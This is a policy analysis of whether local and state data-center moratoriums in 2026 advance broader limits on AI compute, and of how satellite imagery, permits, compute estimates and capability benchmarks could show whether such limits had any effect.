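### Critics with other goals

Many people who sympathize with local campaigns want them to lead to something other than stronger limits on computing power. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call local objections legitimate but only a starting point. They think AI companies can tolerate losing many proposed sites and may welcome a fight over buildings because it distracts from their growing economic and political power. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and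 Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it.

Schneier and Sanders would tax AI computation, restrict irresponsible uses, and develop AI under public control. They regard much of the political fight over AI safety as marketing by rival companies. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* is more hostile to moratoriums, calling them "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" that would probably concentrate wealth further. Brookings accepts temporary pauses if officials use the time to collect data, negotiate benefits for residents, and protect them from higher electricity bills.

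These disagreements weaken the stepping-stone argument. A community that wins lower bills, cleaner power and a share of the profits may have no further reason to object. A tax on computation might slow the growth of compute, but public AI would need data centers too. Local bans can therefore lead to a lot of new regulation without a limit on compute.

### Why people oppose data centers

Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about the buildings rather than AI. If he is right, most campaigners will be satisfied once a project moves elsewhere. If they are objecting to AI, they are more likely to support further restrictions.

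Polls show that most Americans don't want a data center nearby. Gallup first asked about this in March 2026 and found opposition well above the 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The table also includes polls from Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Heatmap (*Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

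| Poll | Who answered in 2026 | What the question was about | Oppose | Favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, for Gallup | Adults, March | A data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, March | "An AI data center in your community" | 65% | 24% |
| Heatmap | 4,118 registered voters, May | "A data center being built near where you live" | 71% | 21% |
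| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adult citizens, June–July | New data centers in their area | 61% | 14% |

The Annenberg figures are lower partly because a quarter of respondents neither supported nor opposed the idea. Opinion has also changed quickly. A Heatmap poll in the fall of 2025 found 44% in favor and 42% against.

The polls are less helpful about motives. Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. AI wasn't on the list, so the results can't show how many people objected to it.

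In a separate April survey, Gallup let opponents answer in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. According to Zeale, 14% expressed negative views of AI, 13% had specific concerns such as misuse or privacy, and 12% mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers.

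Some people gave more than one reason, so these figures can't be added together. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, but he leaves out answers about jobs, which would raise the upper limit to 39%. Most opponents didn't mention AI, and those worried about AGI in particular must be an even smaller group than those who did.

People's stated reasons for opposing data centers may not be their real ones. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but used data centers to judge the whole AI industry. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that the consultancy Milltown Partners reached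 a similar conclusion from a survey of 6,872 voters. It also cites a Pew poll in which living near a data center made little difference to people's views.

The Salata Institute at Harvard found the opposite in November 2025. It asked 1,000 Americans about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse, and concluded that they judged data centers much like other big industrial projects. The public was still divided on data centers then, so people's motives may have changed since. The studies also used different methods, and the Virginia summary doesn't say how large the effect was.

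The best evidence for Masley's view comes from comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users. If dislike of AI were the main cause of opposition, that second gap should have been much wider. Masley adds that Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in America, which would be odd if people were mainly trying to punish big technology companies.

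Masley is probably right about most opponents, though AI seems to matter to a sizable minority. General unease about AI may also make people more willing to believe bad things about data centers. That would explain why some studies find a connection between this unease and opposition to data centers, even though few people mention AI when asked.

### Did people also start to want stricter AI rules?

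Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, but the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. That share should have grown if local fights led people to want limits on AI, or fallen if the fights distracted them.

This is a problem for strong versions of both arguments, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. If a third of the 12% who turned against data centers had also started to want more AI regulation, support for regulation would have risen by only four points, which surveys with a margin of error of 3.5 points can't reliably detect. Four months is also a short time for people to change their minds about an issue so much broader than data centers.

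Voters seem willing to extend a local ban nationwide. Heatmap found that most respondents, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, supported a nationwide halt to new data centers. Respondents were as likely to support this as a halt in their own state. However, the Rainey Center found that 48% of voters would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if companies built more data centers overseas, while 28% would rather make it easier to build at home. Many voters evidently don't mind data centers moving overseas, which would defeat the purpose of a compute limit.

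AI safety rules might even make people more willing to accept data centers. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reported on a survey of 1,007 likely voters. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep a data center out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails, those shares were 38% and 47%.

The result needs some caution because the institute works on AI policy and "guardrails" is an appealing but vague word. If it is roughly right, though, local opposition gives legislators an opening to pass safety rules in exchange for more public support for construction. That deal would work against people who want less compute, though those who mainly want safer models might welcome it.

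### Will the issue divide the parties?

A treaty with China would need two thirds of the Senate, so neither party could realistically ratify one alone. Opposition to data centers is still bipartisan among voters, though it is stronger among Democrats. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. In the Rainey Center's poll, equal shares of voters trusted each party on data centers.

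Conservatives are organizing too. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a local protest co-hosted by Humans First, a group led by Trump supporter Amy Kremer that opposes AI companies. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman from South Carolina, has supported a moratorium in her state.

Politicians are more divided than voters. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House moratorium bill, all its cosponsors were Democrats, and President Trump has attacked communities that block data centers, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). In November, Arizona's attorney general, a Democrat who supports a statewide moratorium, urged Cochise County to postpone decisions on SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3. The Republican-leaning county's board replied with an angry letter accusing her of meddling in local zoning,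 Heatmap reported.

None of this shows that the Sanders bill caused the division. Trump already favored rapid construction, and the White House might have resisted a Republican senator's moratorium just as much. If Republican voters start to adopt the president's position on data centers, the critics' worry about a party label will look much better founded.

### What followed the pauses of 2026

New York is the clearest case of local opposition leading to a larger restriction. In May, Governor Hochul called data centers "a local decision for municipalities", according to Heatmap. By July she had ordered the statewide pause. But the order is likely to lead to more rules for buildings, because it requires the state's environmental agency to look for ways to regulate how data centers operate.

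New York's AI safety law came before the pause, so the pause neither led to it nor replaced it. Hochul was already negotiating the text of the RAISE Act in December 2025, when Transformer (2025) reported that she wanted to replace it with wording from California's law. Legislators introduced the much stronger RAISE Act 2.0 about three and a half months after the pause began. The pause didn't stop them from proposing limits on AI development, but they may have proposed the bill for unrelated reasons. A better test will be whether the bill passes and whether anyone opposes it by arguing that the state has already acted.

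Evidence from other states is hard to interpret. Illinois has an AI safety law, and its governor announced a pause in tax breaks for data centers in 2026. California has no statewide moratorium on building data centers, but its SB 27 would limit research compute, which suggests that a building ban isn't a necessary first step toward stronger limits.

Texas fits Masley's account better. Governor Abbott's freeze on environmental permits ended about two weeks after the November elections, so he could take credit for acting while most construction continued. But the timing doesn't show his motives, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have backed strict rules on AI models.

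Even if states that ban data centers also tend to pass AI safety laws, neither may be causing the other, because voters who distrust AI may demand both. The same problem affects the argument that a national ban would be a hopeful sign. A country willing to pass one might well accept stronger limits, but it might have accepted them without the ban.

### Should safety advocates join local campaigns?

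One advocate doesn't think moratoriums are good policy but would support them in exchange for some influence over their content. The advocate would ask a friendly county commissioner to add a clause forbidding companies to release untested AI models in the county, or try to get similar language into a ballot measure. Even if the clause failed, people would have to think about what counts as an untested model.

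Adding a clause that regulates AI models to a county's data-center ban might attract attention with little effort, but it could endanger the ban. Hill County's moratorium didn't survive a lawsuit over the county's authority, and a county has an even weaker claim to regulate AI models. The clause could give a developer easy grounds to sue.

Masley would talk to local campaigners but wouldn't repeat claims he thinks are false, particularly about water. *Understanding AI* agrees that data centers use little water compared with farms and factories, although almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. Safety advocates already ask people to believe something extraordinary about future AI, and Masley thinks they will lose credibility if they are careless about facts anyone can check. He knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false claims.

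Existing alliances have been uneasy. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam in a 2026 North Carolina congressional primary, while a political committee led by an AI safety advocate backed Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told *Understanding AI* that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Advocates can support a local pause without accepting every argument for it. If they say openly that the pause will hardly delay AGI and that their real goal is stronger limits, they avoid most of the damage to credibility that Masley fears. But their attention is still limited, and a month spent on a county zoning fight can't go toward a bill like SB 27.

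### What would change each side's mind?

Masley says he would be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls on China. That is a demanding test, and smaller signs should count too. If legislators who sponsored data center bans went on to sponsor limits on training or research compute, there would be less reason to worry that they would stop at the bans. If Republicans joined them, there would also be less reason to worry that the issue would become identified with one party.

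Local bans would look less like a first step toward stronger limits if campaign groups disbanded after winning, or if the next laws dealt only with electricity bills and noise. It would be much stronger evidence against this view if legislators began citing a moratorium as a reason to reject rules on AI models.

The fairest test would compare places where a moratorium narrowly passed with places where one narrowly failed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. The close votes in Memphis show that such cases exist. Researchers could survey residents in many such places over several years and track how their state legislators voted on AI bills. Faster growth in support for limits on AI where moratoriums passed would be the first good evidence for the stepping-stone argument, while slower growth there would support Masley's warning about scarce attention.

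## How would anyone tell whether a limit had worked?

Researchers can often tell whether a ban stopped a particular data center, but they couldn't tell from current data whether a one-year state ban had slowed AI. World compute would probably have to fall about 20% short of expectations before anyone could distinguish the shortfall from ordinary forecasting error, and even a large state's ban would probably reduce it by less than 1%. Researchers might be able to detect the effect of a long national ban if they recorded their expectations before it began.

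### From refused projects to AI capability

A refused permit is easy to trace to the council that refused it, but it is weak evidence about AGI. Six measurements link permit refusals to AGI, each closer than the last to what supporters of a slowdown care about but harder to attribute to the policy. Epoch AI is the best public source for most of them, and its *Methodology* gives error ranges for its data on individual sites.

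| What to measure | Best current source | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| Projects refused or delayed | SemiAnalysis, which reviews each project | None |
| Capacity lost after relocation | No direct source, though Epoch AI tracks sites that companies are building or running | 80% of estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 |
| World's installed compute | Epoch AI, from chip sales | Within a factor of about 1.5 for most chips |
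| Compute that frontier companies use | Epoch AI | From within 14% for SpaceXAI to a range of 1.0–2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind |
| Size of the largest training runs | Epoch AI | Growth of fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold |
| AI capability | METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index | Growth rates are more reliable than levels |

Nobody publishes figures for how much capacity is lost after accounting for projects that relocate. Epoch AI records a data center only once construction has started, so its data leaves out projects that a county refused. Other groups count refusals, but their counts differ widely and don't match each refused site with its replacement. To do that, someone would have to track individual developers, recording which sites each one gave up and what it started building over the next two years.

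The figures for world compute include chips that have been delivered but not installed. The company figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) cover only five American developers and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, involve some guesswork. Spending is a useful check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If a limit sharply reduced that growth, the company's accounts would probably show it within a few quarters.

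Developers disclose much less about training runs. In mid-2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's records was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That model was about a year old, and frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. Other developers had probably completed larger runs without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the computing power used. So if training runs appear to stop growing, companies may just have become more secretive.

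### What satellites and permits reveal

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs so much cooling. Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. They then check satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. A warehouse wouldn't have all of these. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, but to count fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

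Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of their power supply. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model put the towers' total capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow listed in a permit.

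Permits can also provide an independent estimate of a site's power capacity. Diesel generators need an air-quality permit, and the application usually lists their number and size. Developers often install enough to run the whole site, though less often at the largest AI campuses. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

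The method can produce large errors if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Data centers below 100 MW are also easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its records cover 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

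Estimating a data center's compute from its power also requires guessing which chips are inside. By Epoch AI's figures, the Abilene campus has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has about 790. New chips can also add compute with little visible construction, so an observer who watched only for new buildings would miss most of the growth projected for Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will rise 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while its compute rises 4.5-fold.

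Satellite images are also a good check on company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. Khazna expected the site to be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

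If the Emirates had restricted data centers in early 2025, someone relying on Khazna's first announcement might have attributed a delay of more than a year to the restriction, but the images show that the original schedule was never realistic.

The federation also examined xAI's first data center in Memphis. Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines on the site, although the federation says xAI had permission for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. Residents could use the same method to check whether a company was obeying a limit on construction.

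It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. Ordinary images can't show the chips inside or how heavily they are being used. The federation suggests trying satellites that detect heat, such as HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026 and can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a ban takes effect in 2027 and compute grows more slowly in 2028. Researchers can't observe 2028 without the ban, so they need to estimate how fast compute would have grown.

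One way to tell is to publish forecasts before the ban begins and compare them with what happens. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, from June 2026, reported that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But it forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth would return to trend around the end of that year. If a ban began in January 2027, anyone unaware of this forecast might think the ban had stopped the growth of the largest sites almost immediately.

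Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to a limit. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five sites would reach 1 GW of total power by July 2026. Total power is typically about 30% higher than IT power, and on that basis three of the sites had passed 1 GW by late November 2026. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1 GW in May, was at about 880 MW. A Microsoft campus near Atlanta, which Epoch AI had expected to reach it in March but had called borderline, was at about 830 MW. Neither state had a statewide ban, so a delay of six months or more doesn't show that a restriction worked. Some of the gap may also come from changes in how Epoch AI estimates power.

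Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that turns any assumed path of compute growth into a forecast of AI capability, measured in time horizons. Researchers could run it with and without a proposed ban and publish both forecasts in advance. They would need to update it first, because it assumes the old seven-month doubling time.

Another approach is to compare similar counties or states with and without a ban. This works well for measuring what a ban kept out of one place, but it can overstate the total reduction when developers build elsewhere instead. Suppose developers plan to build 1,000 MW in each of two states. State A bans data centers, and developers move 800 MW of the capacity planned there to State B. State A now gets nothing and State B gets 1,800 MW. An analyst who assumes that State A would have looked like State B without the ban will conclude that the ban stopped 1,800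 MW, when it reduced the total by only 200 MW.

Comparing A with a distant state that received none of the relocated projects would lower the estimate to 1,000 MW. That is the right figure for residents of A, but it is still five times the total loss of compute. Researchers could instead add up construction everywhere the projects might have gone. But a wider area includes more unrelated changes, and for AI chips the area may have to be the whole world.

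The last option is to extend the trend from before the limit. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reported Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that world compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Over a more recent year, which excluded the 2023 surge, it grew only 2.6-fold. An analyst who used the January trend as a baseline would have found compute 21% below expectations, equivalent to a delay of about three months, even though there was no national ban.

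Capability trends have also changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to restrictions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, it rose by 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If a limit on compute had begun that month, it would have appeared to speed up AI progress.

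Comparison with a trend that the ban shouldn't affect can be more informative. A building ban doesn't directly stop TSMC from making chips, so if chip deliveries kept growing while the number of running chips fell behind, a shortage of buildings would be a likely cause. Current estimates of running chips are too rough to show a small gap.

### A one-year state ban, worked through

Suppose a state bans data centers for a year and turns away proposals for 4 GW. To estimate the effect on world compute, one has to guess how many of the projects were real and how many companies build elsewhere. This example uses half and four fifths:

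| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The state refuses 4 GW | 4,000 MW |
| Half would never have opened anyway | 2,000 MW |
| Developers build four fifths of the rest elsewhere | 400 MW |
| About 30% of IT power is added for cooling and other overhead, so divide by 1.3 | 310 MW of IT power |
| Each megawatt of IT power supports about 1,100 H100-equivalents, the average at the five largest sites | 340,000 H100-equivalents |

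The world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, so the loss is 0.7%. By the delay formula, that sets world compute back less than three days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because most of the refused campuses would have opened a year or two later, when the world total was much larger.

Nobody could detect a 0.7% loss in data on world compute. The January trend was off by 21%, and the bottom of its 90% interval was 18% below the central estimate, so 20% is a reasonable guess at the smallest shortfall that would be detectable after a year. That is 10 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times what this ban removes. Under the same assumptions, states would have to refuse nearly 120 GW to cause a shortfall that large. Even if all 4 GW had been real and developers had built none of it elsewhere, the loss would be under 7%.

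Revisions to the data can also be larger than the effect of a limit. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, while later estimates put the total at the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Some of the difference may come from counting more recent sales, but it is many times larger than the loss from this ban.

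A one-year national ban might be barely detectable. If companies built half of the lost capacity abroad, compute would be about three months behind, a shortfall of about 20%. If they built none of it abroad, the shortfall would be more than 40% and easy to detect.

### Other causes to rule out

Even a 40% shortfall could have a cause other than the limit. Long waits for grid connections would also delay data centers in places without a ban. Satellite images could help identify these delays by showing finished buildings next to unfinished substations.

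A chip shortage would leave completed data centers without enough hardware, whereas a building ban would leave chips with no data centers to house them. This distinction will matter soon, because the recent signs of slower growth may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales in the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI. A memory shortage would also reduce chip deliveries, but memory prices would help distinguish it from a ban. They should rise if memory is scarce and fall if a ban has reduced demand for chips.

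The effects of tighter financing may be the hardest to separate from those of a ban. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August, it concluded from a study of Anthropic that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, but the stock market crashed in November. If lenders become more cautious in 2027, construction could fall whether or not any state acts. The weakest borrowers would probably cut back first, including in states without bans. A ban could also frighten lenders, and the fall in financing would then be partly an effect of the ban.

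Other changes can hide a limit's effect. If AI makes researchers more productive while a limit reduces their compute, capability might keep growing at its old rate even though the limit is working. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and still reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret it. Outsiders would find it even harder to separate the two influences.

### How well do capability measures still work?

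In late 2026, time horizons can still be used to detect a large change in the speed of progress, but not a delay of a few weeks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models have a time horizon of about a work week, meaning they can complete tasks that take a person that long, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging their successful attempts, and it treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times and including failed attempts. The doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor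 of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

If a limit on compute lengthened the doubling time for time horizons from 3.6 months to 7.2, they would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold, and researchers would probably notice. A one-month delay would be harder to detect because it would lower time horizons by only about 18%. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' time horizons, lowering them by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

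Equal percentage gains in time horizon also don't always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models have now passed that easier range, but a trend that includes it may be too fast a baseline for later progress.

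The tests are running out of hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR has added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but people have to judge the results. If METR changes its tests again while a limit is in force, it will need to run the same models on both versions so that a harder test isn't mistaken for slower progress.

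Pretraining loss might show the effect of a compute limit sooner, although it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who has published Anthropic's loss curve, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But OpenAI tests its models on its own code, as Cotra and Denain note, so other companies probably can't measure theirs on the same scale. A lasting slowdown in progress on ECI, time horizons and loss at several companies would be much better evidence than a change in any one measure.

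### Export controls, chip tracking and training caps

The same chain applies to export controls, starting with the number of chips denied and ending with AI capability in China and elsewhere. The controls are failing if Chinese data centers contain more compute than licensed imports, old stockpiles and domestic factories can explain. But estimates of domestic production differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). The lower figure may include only chips made entirely in China. An investigator who relied on it could mistake about 600,000 of Huawei's chips for smuggled ones.

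Comparing China with the United States would also exaggerate how much export controls slow AI overall. A chip that goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one counts twice, because it lowers China's total and raises the American one, while the world total stays the same. The same happens when a data center moves to a neighboring state. Epoch AI's import data can help track where chips go, but finding out whether there are fewer of them requires measuring computing power worldwide.

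The clearest sign that chip tracking has failed is a chip that turns up somewhere other than its recorded location. Few alarms could mean that smuggling has stopped or that smugglers have learned to fool the system. To find out which, a government could secretly move 100 chips and see how many the system detects. If it detects 60, investigators should assume they are missing many real cases too. This would test whether the tracking works but not whether it slows AI, since a chip that stays in its registered data center can still train a frontier model.

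A cap on training runs can fail even if every developer obeys it. The sign of failure would be models trained within the cap still improving at the old rate, about 14 ECI points a year. Better algorithms, longer reasoning or secret training could cause that. Inspectors could look for secret training by checking whether each data center's operator can account for its chips' time. If every operator could, and models still improved as fast as before, developers would be obeying a cap that no longer limited what their models could do.
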